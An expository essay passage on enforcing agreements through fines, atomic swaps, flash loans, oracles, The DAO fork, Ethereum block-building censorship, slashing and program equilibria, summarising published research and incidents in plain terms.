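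The obstacle here is the participation constraint, which requires that nobody expects to be worse off by joining. A government that can compel people to take part can avoid it. The Royal Swedish Academy suggests that this may partly explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where such projects required unanimous consent. When a public project needs everyone's agreement, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even if everyone knows they could all gain.

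### Fines, detection and the decision to join

Nobody can force states to join an agreement on AI chips, and AI developers may be able to stay out of a voluntary agreement too. Such an agreement has to make joining better than staying out, and following the rules better than secretly breaking them. A fine that discourages secret violations can also make staying out the better choice.

Suppose membership is worth $50 million to a developer and following the rules costs it $20 million. A member that secretly breaks the rules saves the $20 million and makes another $30 million. Inspectors catch and fine half of the cheats, but they wrongly fine one honest member in ten. With a fine of $100 million, an honest member expects to gain $20 million and a cheat expects to gain $30 million, so developers join and cheat. At $200 million, an honest member expects to gain $10 million and a cheat expects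 to lose $20 million, so developers join and comply. At $400 million, even an honest member expects to lose $10 million, so developers stay out.

| Share of cheats fined | Share of honest members fined | Fine must exceed | Fine must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | $333m | $300m |
| 50% | 10% | $125m | $300m |
| 75% | 10% | $77m | $300m |
| 50% | 5% | $111m | $600m |

If inspectors catch only a quarter of the cheats, no fine works, because a fine large enough to deter cheating also drives honest developers away. Better detection lowers the fine needed, at no cost to honest members. Reducing wrongful fines helps both to deter cheating and to keep honest developers in the agreement.

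In practice, detection may cost honest members money, since inspectors might see their trade secrets. If this cost each member $15 million, the largest acceptable fine in the first three rows would fall from $300 million to $150 million. Membership may also be worth less when rivals stay out. With a $200 million fine, an honest member bears $40 million in compliance costs and expected wrongful fines, so it would have no reason to stay if the value of membership fell from $50 million to $40 million.

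Wrongful fines can also be deliberate. If the body that runs the agreement keeps the fines, it has the same motive to invent breaches as the auctioneer has to invent a bid of 99. Giving the money to someone else would remove that motive, provided the recipient has no influence over the inspectors.

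## Atomic swaps and flash loans

Some trades in digital assets need no fines or inspectors because they happen either in full or not at all, a property computer scientists call atomicity. Of the mechanisms in use, atomicity probably comes closest to making defection impossible, as long as everything at stake is an entry on a blockchain.

### Swapping a bitcoin for 20 ether

Suppose Alice has 1 bitcoin, Bob has 20 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and each wants what the other has. Whoever pays first may get nothing in return. They could trade through a company that holds both assets for them, but they would have to trust it. In 2013, someone posting as TierNolan on a Bitcoin forum proposed a way to trade without such a company, according to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025).

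An atomic swap uses two hashed timelock contracts. Each holds an asset, pays it to the other person if they supply a secret that matches a published hash, and lets the owner take it back after a deadline. *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps* (Han, Lin and Yu, 2019) gives the default deadlines as 48 and 24 hours.

1. Alice picks a long random number as the secret and computes its hash. She locks her bitcoin under that hash. Bob can take the bitcoin if he supplies the secret within 48 hours, and after that Alice can take it back.
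2. Bob checks Alice's lock, then locks his 20 ether under the same hash. Alice can take the ether if she supplies the secret by hour 24, and after that Bob can take it back.
3. Alice claims the ether by sending the secret to Bob's contract, which makes the secret public.
4. Bob copies the secret and claims the bitcoin with it.

To take the ether, Alice has to publish the secret Bob needs to take the bitcoin, and he then has at least 24 hours to use it. Bob can't take the bitcoin first, because he can't work out the secret from its hash. If Alice never claims the ether, both get their own assets back.

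The order of the steps and the gap between the deadlines matter. If Bob locked his ether before Alice had locked her bitcoin, she could take the ether without giving up any bitcoin. If the two locks expired together, Alice could claim the ether in the last minute and take back her bitcoin before Bob could react.

Herlihy (2018), in *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, proved three guarantees for such swaps among any number of people. If everyone follows the protocol, every transfer takes place. If some people deviate, nobody who followed it ends up worse off, apart from having had assets locked up for a while. And no group can gain by deviating. The guarantees require a chain of payments leading from each participant to every other. Otherwise, some participants would be paying people who give them nothing back, even indirectly, and would do better to keep their money.

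The swap thus puts into practice the rule that cancels a deal unless both players cooperate.

### The free option

Herlihy assumes that each participant prefers the trade to no trade, since otherwise they wouldn't have agreed to it. But prices move while the assets are locked. Alice holds the secret, so she can watch the market until hour 24 and then decide whether to go ahead.

Suppose that 20 ether are worth 1 bitcoin at the start and are equally likely to be worth 1.05 or 0.95 bitcoin by the deadline. If ether has risen, Alice claims it and gains 0.05 bitcoin. If it has fallen, she lets the locks expire and keeps her bitcoin. On average, she gains 0.025 bitcoin and Bob loses the same amount, compared with not swapping.

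Alice has a call option, which is the right to buy something at a fixed price by a fixed date. Buyers in financial markets pay for such options, but Alice gets hers free. Han and colleagues applied a standard pricing model to eight pairs of currencies, mostly cryptocurrencies traded against bitcoin, using prices from May 2018 to May 2019. They found that a 24-hour option was worth about 1 to 2.3 per cent of the asset, compared with about 0.3 per cent for stocks and ordinary currencies. On a swap of 20 ether, Bob would be giving Alice an option worth about 0.2 to 0.46 ether.

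Bob has a choice too, because he can check the price after Alice locks her bitcoin and before he locks his ether. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs*, Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya (2020) worked backwards from the last step to find when each side would continue. Bob withdraws if his ether has risen a lot, since he would rather keep it. He also withdraws if it has fallen a lot. He would like to sell at the old price, but he expects Alice to back out and doesn't want his ether locked up for nothing. The more volatile the price, the fewer swaps succeed, even at the best agreed exchange rate. If Bob never locks his ether, Alice still pays one transaction fee to lock her bitcoin and another to recover it (*Open problems in cross-chain protocols*, 2021).

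Han and colleagues propose that Alice lock a deposit on Bob's blockchain, which goes to Bob if he has to take his ether back. In the example above, a deposit of 0.05 bitcoin would wipe out her average gain. The deposit adds deterrence to prevention, and it has deterrence's usual weakness: the designer has to guess the stakes. If ether fell by 10 per cent, Alice would save 0.1 bitcoin by walking away and lose only 0.05. The largest daily moves in Han and colleagues' cryptocurrency data ranged from 8 to 25 per cent.

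### Missed deadlines

Walking away costs the other person an opportunity. Missing a deadline can cost them the whole asset.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| **Both claim in time** | 20 ether | 1 bitcoin |
| **Bob never locks his ether** | 1 bitcoin | 20 ether |
| **Alice never claims** | 1 bitcoin | 20 ether |
| **Alice claims, but Bob doesn't, and she takes her refund** | 1 bitcoin and 20 ether | Nothing |
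| **Alice reveals the secret after Bob has taken his refund** | Nothing | 1 bitcoin and 20 ether |

In the last two cases, Han and colleagues blame the trader who missed the deadline, since each had about a day to act. That seems fair to a careless trader, but not to one whose computer crashed or whose connection someone cut.

Bob can also lose while online. After he sends his claim, miners, who run the computers that maintain the Bitcoin blockchain, still have to include it in a block. Alice could bribe them to leave it out until hour 48, and any bribe below 1 bitcoin would leave her ahead. *Fairness in the Wild*, by Chung, Masserova and colleagues, discusses their protocol Rapidash, which is designed so that following the rules still pays when a trader and miners collude.

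Blockchains also occasionally replace their latest blocks with a competing version. If the replaced blocks included Alice's lock, she could spend her bitcoin elsewhere after taking the ether. At a developers' meeting recorded in *Socratic Seminar* (2020), one participant warned, "It is not like you get the atomicity for free", and another, Bob McElrath, recalled a theorem that such an exchange is impossible without a trusted third party. A swap uses the two blockchains in place of that third party.

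### Loans that cannot default

A swap takes hours because neither blockchain can undo an entry on the other. On a single blockchain, the whole exchange can fit into one transaction, so nobody has time to wait before deciding whether to complete it. A transaction can contain many steps, and if any step fails in a way that halts the program, the network discards them all.

Flash loans rely on atomicity. A smart contract lends a stranger any amount it holds, without collateral or a credit check, provided the money is returned within the same transaction. The contract's last step checks its balance. If the loan and the fee aren't there, the whole transaction fails, including the payout, so a borrower who doesn't repay never receives the money. Mandin's Bank of Canada paper, *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (2025), describes the default risk as zero.

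Suppose ether costs 1,000 digital dollars on one exchange and 1,010 on another. A trader with no capital borrows a million, buys 1,000 ether, sells it for 1,010,000, repays the million with a fee of 500 and keeps 9,500. If the second exchange's price has dropped to 995 by the time the transaction runs, the sale brings in only 995,000. The trader can't repay, so the network cancels both the purchase and the sale. The trader loses only the charge for processing the transaction, and the lender loses nothing. Borrowers also use flash loans to replace the collateral behind an existing loan without first raising the money to repay that loan, according to *Protecting DeFi Platforms against Non-Price Flash Loan Attacks* (2025).

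The lender still has to trust its own contract's code and the blockchain that runs it. The guarantee also covers only actions that the blockchain can undo if the borrower fails to repay, so nobody can use a flash loan to buy a house or pay wages.

### Borrowed money for attacks

A flash lender gets its money back even when the borrower uses it to steal from someone else. Many lending contracts set a customer's borrowing limit using the market price of the collateral. Someone with enough money can push that price up briefly, borrow against the inflated value and never repay. This used to require a fortune, but with a flash loan the attacker needs only the skill to write the transaction and enough money to pay the fees. If the attempt fails, the network undoes it like any other failed transaction.

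The first such attacks came in February 2020. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, calculated that two of them earned returns of more than 500,000 per cent on the attackers' own money. Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers shift to logic exploits, study finds*, reports that the criminologist Tim Hall and Remo Stieger later counted 72 attacks up to July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. That was about 18 per cent of everything attackers took from decentralised finance, the lending and trading services that run on smart contracts. One attack, which cost $181 million, targeted a platform's voting system. Where votes come with tokens, an attacker can borrow enough tokens for a majority, approve a payment to himself and return the tokens, all in one transaction.

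Price manipulation caused most of the losses until January 2022, but from then until July 2024 flaws in the contracts' own logic accounted for 55 per cent of losses. Better price data doesn't fix those flaws, and professional audits have missed some of them. In October 2026 an attacker used a flash loan to help take about $1.01 million from a fund on the Avalanche blockchain, according to EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026).

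Hall and Stieger call the attacks significant "but not existential". There was only one six-month period in which losses exceeded 0.5 per cent of the amount borrowed through flash loans. However, this compares losses with the volume of lending, and most of the victims were neither lenders nor borrowers. Flash loans didn't create the flaws, since a rich attacker could have exploited many of them anyway, but they let people who weren't rich do the same.

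### Where the ledger ends

Atomicity covers only what the ledger controls. Herlihy's example of a three-way swap, in which Carol sells her Cadillac, assumes that her state records car titles on a blockchain. The swap transfers the title, but Carol could still refuse to hand over the keys. Herlihy remarks that his theorem would fail if Carol had a drone drop the car in Alice's driveway without recording the transfer.

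A smart contract can't look up whether the car arrived. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that every computer in the network has to rerun the program and get the same result, whereas a website may return different answers at different times. A person or service, called an oracle, therefore has to write the fact onto the blockchain. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) uses the example of a contract for orange juice concentrate, which can hold the payment but needs a report that the juice was delivered. If the report is false, the contract still acts on it and makes the wrong payment.

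False price reports have caused large losses, even though prices are among the easiest facts to check. Attackers took more than $400 million in 41 oracle manipulations in 2022, according to the same paper on AI oracles. In *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, White describes a more recent case in which an attacker forged a price update that valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, then borrowed against it.

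Using several reporters makes bribery more expensive. Suppose a payment of 100 depends on a majority of five reporters, each of whom has put down a deposit of 20 that a liar would forfeit. Bribing three of them costs a little over 60, so it is profitable. If the deposits were 40, bribing three would cost over 120 and lose money. But someone has to establish that a reporter lied before her deposit can be taken, and the blockchain has no record of that either. A contract could instead hold the payment in escrow until the buyer and seller both confirm delivery, but either could then extort the other by refusing to confirm.

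Honest reporters can also disagree about what the words of a contract mean. Polymarket, a betting site that settles wagers on real events through smart contracts, had $345 million in bets on a peace deal with Iran when the parties reached an interim agreement. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports a dispute over whether that counted as "permanent" peace. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports that a lawsuit the following month alleged that the site's process for deciding outcomes is open to manipulation. AI systems could read the evidence faster than human reporters, but the paper on AI oracles recommends combining them with human oversight. The parties to a contract would also still have to trust whoever ran the AI systems.

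A contract can settle some purchases without anyone reporting whether the seller delivered. If Alice offers a reward for the factors of a large number, the contract can check an answer by multiplying the factors. Checking a translator's work is harder because no calculation can settle whether it is good. An agreement between two AI developers not to train models above a certain size is difficult to enforce for a different reason. Training is a computation, but it happens on the developers' own chips and leaves no trace on the blockchain. Each developer could lock up $100 million for the other to collect after a breach, but either could then gain $100 million by falsely reporting one.

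## The DAO theft and who can overrule a blockchain

A smart contract can also fail because of a mistake in its code, even if every report it receives is true. In June 2016, somebody took ether worth more than $60 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, using only functions that the contract offered to every investor. Less than five weeks later, Ethereum's developers and most of its miners changed the ledger to give the money back.

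### A fund run by its code

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", had no managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on which projects its smart contract should fund. *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) reports that The DAO raised more than $150 million in May 2016. Under the terms on its website, quoted in a Bitcoin Magazine legal analysis, the code on the blockchain was the agreement and no other document could modify it.

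An investor who wanted to leave had to "split" her share into a new fund, called a child DAO. The split function moved her ether to the child DAO, then sent her any rewards, and only then set her balance to zero. This order was unsafe because the recipient of a payment on Ethereum can be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. Suppose an attacker has 100 ether in the fund. The contract moves 100 to his child DAO and sends the reward to his program, which immediately calls the split function again. His recorded balance is still 100, so the contract moves another 100. After twenty rounds he has 2,000 ether in the child DAO, all within a single transaction. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained the method on the day of the theft in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016).

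The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. Other investors couldn't save their shares by splitting too. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) pointed out that every child DAO ran the same faulty code, so the attacker could follow them in. But the fund's waiting periods also applied to him, and Buterin estimated that the attacker couldn't withdraw the ether from his child DAO for about 27 days.

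### Whether it was theft

An open letter supposedly from the attacker soon appeared, thanking The DAO for 3,641,694 ether. Its author called the repeated splitting an "intentional feature" and objected to the word "theft". CryptoCoinsNews reported that Buterin doubted the letter's digital signature, so the attacker may not have written it.

If the code is the whole agreement, anything the code allows is within the agreement. But investors thought they were getting a way to withdraw their own shares, and nobody would knowingly buy into a fund that let one member withdraw everyone else's. A court interpreting a written contract can ask what the parties meant, while the computers that run a smart contract just execute the code as written.

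A Reddit user answered the attacker with an open letter that used his own logic. Ethereum's code lets each miner choose which transactions to include, so miners could refuse his without breaking a rule either. This is a good reply, but it justifies only stopping him from spending the ether, not taking it out of his account, which required new code.

### Overruling the contract

The developers first tried a freeze, under which miners would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. On 28 June, Lange (2016) reported in *Security Alert* that the freeze would let attackers make miners run long computations without paying for them, which could keep legitimate transactions out. The developers abandoned the freeze. Meanwhile, according to Fortune (2016), a group of friendly hackers known as Robin Hood tried to take the money back and partly succeeded.

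That left a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that computers running the old software reject. Under the plan Wilcke (2016) set out in *To fork or not to fork*, the software would move all the ether in a list of accounts to a recovery contract at block 1,920,000, and investors could then claim 1 ether for every 100 tokens. Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supported the network's development, nor any other single body could make this decision. A poll called carbonvote, weighted by how much ether each voter held, determined whether Geth, a leading program for running Ethereum, would adopt the fork by default.

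The fork on 20 July 2016 moved about 12 million ether, and roughly 85 per cent of miners followed it, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). The malicious transactions remained in the ledger, although Fortune described the fork as a full rollback of them. The fork moved the ether by what Buterin called an "irregular state change", an entry that no account holder had signed. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork* still lists this exception in Ethereum's specification and calls the ether "stolen funds".

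A minority kept the unaltered ledger and named it Ethereum Classic. They adopted the principle "Code is law" in the Ethereum Classic declaration of independence. They argued that if a majority can alter one entry, people can no longer rely on any of them, and they asked who should decide right and wrong in a community that spans many countries. They also complained that carbonvote had been unofficial until a day before the decision to fork. But Ethereum Classic's principles allow changes that fix or upgrade the protocol, so somebody still has to judge what counts as a fix.

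Nobody could overrule the blockchain alone. Developers had to write the change, miners had to run it, and users and exchanges had to treat the new ledger as the real one. But a few programmers chose the default, which applied to every operator who did nothing. The rescue also depended on the ether staying in a few known accounts for weeks. If the attacker had sold it, a fork would have had to take it from innocent buyers. Buterin advised programmers to keep most contracts below about $10 million until the community had more experience with bugs, which AI systems now help to find.

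### How a transaction reaches a block

Hard forks are rare and public. Choosing which transactions enter the ledger every twelve seconds, and in what order, is a more routine form of control.

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, who deposit ether (known as their stake) and vote on blocks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, describe the usual route of a transaction:

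1. A user signs the transaction and either broadcasts it to a public waiting area, called the mempool, or sends it privately to a builder.
2. Traders called searchers look for profitable orderings. A searcher who sees a large purchase coming can buy just before it and sell just after it.
3. Builders combine the searchers' bundles with other transactions into complete blocks, and bid for the next place in the ledger.
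4. Relays check the blocks and send the highest bid, with a short summary of the block, to the validator whose turn it is.
5. The validator signs the summary without seeing the transactions. The relay then releases the full block, and other validators vote on it.

The validator signs the block without seeing its contents, so it can't copy the builder's profitable trades, but both have to trust the relay. As of December 2025, more than 92.5 per cent of blocks went through a relay in this way.

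MEV Watch, a site that tracks censorship on Ethereum, gives these shares for one day in 2026:

| | Largest | Second | Third | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builders** | Titan, 54.1% | Quasar, 19.4% | BuilderNet, 12.6% | 86.1% |
| **Relay operators** | bloXroute, 36.4% | Ultra Sound, 28.7% | Titan, 24.1% | 89.2% |

The relay figures are shares of deliveries, because several relays can deliver the same block. Neither row includes blocks that validators build themselves. The builders' shares vary over time. Earlier in the year, Rated's *PBS Landscape* put the same three builders' combined share at 96 per cent, with BuilderNet at almost 30.

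In late 2022 no builder made more than a fifth of the blocks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the growth in concentration since then partly to exclusive deals. Traders prefer to send their transactions to the builder most likely to win, and that builder wins because it has transactions its rivals lack. Between September 2023 and August 2025, 75 exclusive streams of transactions supplied 71 per cent of builders' trading-related revenue. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026), whose firm has invested in Titan's parent company, report in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* that Titan builds about half of all blocks but keeps 80 to 85 per cent of the surplus left to builders after they pay validators. Part of that surplus later goes back to traders as refunds. A leading builder can still lose its position. In 2025 Beaverbuild was level with Titan at about 40 per cent of blocks, but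 it then joined BuilderNet and some of its main customers moved to Titan.

Voting power is concentrated too. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) cites several studies that found a small number of validators hold much of it. Many people stake through services that pool customers' ether, so one company can run thousands of validators and decide which relays they all use.

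### Sanctioned transactions

In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pool people's deposits so that outsiders can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which depositor. Nobody could switch the contracts off, but some relays, including the largest at the time, Flashbots, began filtering out transactions that involved the sanctioned addresses. By November about 80 per cent of blocks came through filtering relays, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*.

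Sanctioned transactions still reached the ledger, because a transaction needs only one willing builder and relay. If each block has an 80 per cent chance of excluding it, a transaction waits five blocks on average, or one minute, and has about a 1 per cent chance of waiting more than twenty blocks, or four minutes. Even if 99 per cent of blocks excluded it, the average wait would be only 20 minutes. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) concluded that the sanctions delayed transactions without excluding them. The filters also missed some transactions. Flashbots took two days to add the addresses that the Treasury listed on 8 November, and *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found sanctioned transactions in blocks from every relay that had promised to comply.

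Many validators then switched to relays that didn't filter, and the filtered share fell to 27 per cent at one point. In MEV Watch's 2026 figures, relays it labels as filtering made 38.7 per cent of deliveries. MEV Watch assigns those labels by hand and doesn't inspect the blocks' contents.

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because contracts that nobody can own or change are not property that it can block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals plunged after the sanctions, that the pools for large sums emptied first, and that use had still not recovered by June 2025. The contracts worked throughout, but the people who kept using them became easier to trace because they had fewer other depositors to hide among.

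### The price of a delay

A delay of a minute can matter a great deal just before a deadline. Spiesberger and Hartenstein (2026), in *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists*, calculate that a bribe of €0.10 per block would keep out the median transaction. At that price, blocking somebody's claim in an atomic swap for 24 hours, or 7,200 blocks, would cost €720. If the victim responds by raising her fee to €5, she pays it once, but the briber has to beat it in every block, which would cost about €37,000 over the day. A bidder who offers the same fee in an auction that closes in one minute has much less protection, because the briber has to outbid her in only five blocks, for about €25.

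Developers plan to introduce a scheme called FOCIL, in which a committee of validators lists transactions that the builder must include. One honest member is enough to get a transaction onto the list. But members lose nothing by leaving one off, and Spiesberger and Hartenstein calculate that bribing the whole committee would cost less than €2 per block. They propose instead that each builder publish the transactions it left out, and that the next builder include them or forfeit its entire reward for the block. They estimate that this would make longer delays about ten times as expensive.

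Another planned upgrade, Glamsterdam, would write the split between builders and validators into Ethereum's rules (Chowdhary, 2026, *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*). It should make validators less dependent on relays. Zhang and colleagues trace the concentration of builders to the split itself, so the upgrade probably won't spread block building more widely. It is due to reach a test network on 15 December 2026 and has no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026).

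### What slashing deters

A validator can sign two contradictory blocks, even though people often describe blockchains as making cheating impossible. Ethereum deters this by slashing, which destroys some or all of the validator's deposit and expels the validator. The two signatures prove the offence, so honest validators are unlikely to be fined wrongly unless they carelessly run the same key on two machines.

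The penalty grows with the number of offenders. A validator that offends alone loses very little. When many offend within a few weeks of each other, each loses a fraction of its deposit equal to about three times the offenders' combined share of all deposits. If they hold 10 per cent, each loses about 30 per cent of its deposit, and if they hold a third, each loses everything.

The design targets the most damaging attack, which is reversing a final block. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two thirds of all deposits have voted for it. Finalising two contradictory blocks therefore takes two groups of voters, each with two thirds of the deposits. Those groups must share at least one third of the deposits, and everyone in the overlap has signed both blocks. The attack therefore costs the attackers at least a third of all the ether on deposit.

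That is a very large fine, but some attackers might be willing to pay it. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) cites the argument that an attacker could bet on a fall in the currency's price and profit from the damage. A hostile state might accept the loss.

Slashing also doesn't punish omissions, because a validator that ignores somebody's messages signs nothing contradictory. Yeo and Zhang describe a coalition that ignores all other validators' messages to shut them out and take their rewards. If the coalition holds two thirds of the voting power, a member's share of the rewards can rise from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent. A validator that stays out earns nothing, so each does best to join. A single public smart contract is enough to recruit them. Their model assumes that the attack goes unnoticed as long as it excludes few enough validators.

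Jiang and colleagues found that the largest validators may do better by refusing to join. If a coalition has to admit nearly everyone to avoid notice, it has little extra reward to share, and a large validator that arrives too late to join loses its whole income. Without the large validators, the small ones would struggle to gather enough votes, so concentrated voting power, usually a weakness, may give some protection against this attack.

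If a coalition took control, it could also keep evidence of its own slashable offences out of the ledger. Everyone else would then have to organise another hard fork to delete the attackers' deposits, the same override that rescued The DAO's investors.

### Leaving for another chain

Defenders of blockchains reply that nobody has to accept this. The software and the ledger are public, so a dissatisfied group can copy both and continue under its own rules, as Ethereum Classic did. Everyone who held ether before the 2016 fork had the same amount on both chains afterwards, as Buterin explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* (2016). Most systems of rules lack this advantage. A company whose AI chips were controlled by a government's key, for example, could not copy the chips and run them under its own rules.

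Leaving could still be expensive, because a transaction signed for one chain was also valid on the other. A person who sold coins on Ethereum Classic could lose the matching ether on Ethereum. Ethereum Classic's founders blamed the Foundation for such losses among exchanges and thousands of users. The Foundation put its resources behind the forked chain, and Ethereum Classic remained far smaller. Its users had left to keep an unalterable ledger, but the chain's smaller size made that ledger cheaper to alter. In 2019 and 2020 attackers gathered enough computing power to reverse recent transactions on the chain.

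A split would probably do more damage today, because many tokens now represent assets held outside the blockchain. If Ethereum split again, every dollar-backed token would exist on both chains, but the company holding the dollar behind it could redeem only one copy. Loans and trades that relied on those tokens would collapse on the chain the company rejected. The company would therefore strongly influence which chain survived, even if it didn't produce blocks or vote.

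Moving to an existing rival blockchain avoids the split but may not bring much more freedom. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that two builders made 88 per cent of the blocks in its data from BNB Smart Chain.

Switching relays has worked much better than switching chains. A validator only has to change its settings to drop a filtering relay, and at worst it misses some of the highest bids. A user who moves to a new chain needs traders, lenders and friends to move too. The threat of leaving can therefore restrain abuses that would drive most users away together, but it does little to protect a small group, such as the users of Tornado Cash, because the majority would hardly notice if they left.

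## Contracts that respond to other contracts

On a public blockchain, anyone can read a smart contract's code, so a player can write a contract whose moves depend on another player's contract. Two strangers can use such contracts to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without fines or a mediator. An extortionist can use them too, because a contract will carry out a threat even when doing so would hurt its owner.

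### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a computer program that plays for them and can read the other player's program first. Both players could, for example, submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two identical programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so the first player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. A player can't get the 3 that goes to a lone defector, because that would require a program that defects while being identical to one that cooperates. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

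The idea depends on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Several earlier authors described the same program, the first in 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022). Tennenholtz extended the result to other games by having the programs punish anyone who submits a different one. The players can then sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on that player, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

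All this assumes that nobody can replace a program after the other side has read it, and that the programs control the moves. A smart contract that nobody can change satisfies both conditions if the moves are payments on its own blockchain.

### Beyond exact copies

If one programmer adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs no longer match and both defect, even though their logic is the same. Strangers who coded the same idea separately would therefore fail to cooperate.

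A more robust program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) developed this approach. If the proof system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with a defector, so nobody can exploit it.

When two of these programs meet, each one's decision depends on the other's, which seems circular. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. The proof system can establish this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs find the proof and cooperate.

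Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the result still holds if each program looks only at proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough. They also formalize the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impractical, but a program can still run the network and check its output. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of nested simulations that is 20 programs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright and the others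 copy it, so both players cooperate. A player who always defects against this program gets a payoff of 3 in the 5 per cent of cases where the program cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulation would start 1.9 more on average, so the number could grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. The paper also proves that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

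*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to predict what an opponent's program will do by reading its code. Renaming a variable shouldn't change the prediction, but the prediction is not a proof, and an opponent could write code to mislead the model.

### The commitment folk theorem

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Suppose two shops each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each would have to be $50 below the other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of on the resulting price. An advertisement is then valid only if it determines a price for every advertisement the competitor might publish.

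Their divorce example works without computers. Each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards a tough one. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching to a tough one, because the other spouse's lawyer would turn aggressive too.

Kalai and colleagues prove that every two-player game has a set of commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the amount the other can't stop them from getting. This includes payoffs that require a joint lottery. In one of their games, two players get 2 each if they fight, but if one gives way, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If their devices jointly toss a fair coin to decide who gives way, each player gets 5 on average. Either player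 can also decline to commit and play the original game.

These results assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends them to players with private information, who can commit to reveal it only if the others do the same. This could overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle to efficient trade between a buyer and a seller, but only if the players can prove that what they reveal is true.

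### Matching what others do

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) study commitments that respond only to the other players' actions, which are simpler than commitments that respond to every possible program. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has four to choose from: always cooperate, always defect, do the same as the other player, or do the opposite. A coordinating contract then searches for an outcome consistent with everyone's commitments.

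If both players commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the players then get mutual cooperation, which both prefer. A player who switches to "always defect" leaves mutual defection as the only consistent outcome and gets 1 instead of 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the new game, though it wasn't one in the original. A player who matches also never gets less than 1.

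The same approach can fund public goods. Suppose three people can each invest up to 10 in a shared project, and each commits to match the average of the other two, rounded down. All three can then invest 10. If one of them instead commits to investing nothing, the others' matching amounts fall from 10 to 5, then 2, 1 and 0, so the free-rider gets nothing. Each player would deposit the money in advance, and the coordinating contract would invest the calculated amounts and return the rest.

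But with four or more players, Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that reaction functions can support every outcome, including terrible ones. The proof assumes that players prefer any outcome to having their commitments conflict. Showing that a good outcome is an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that people will reach it.

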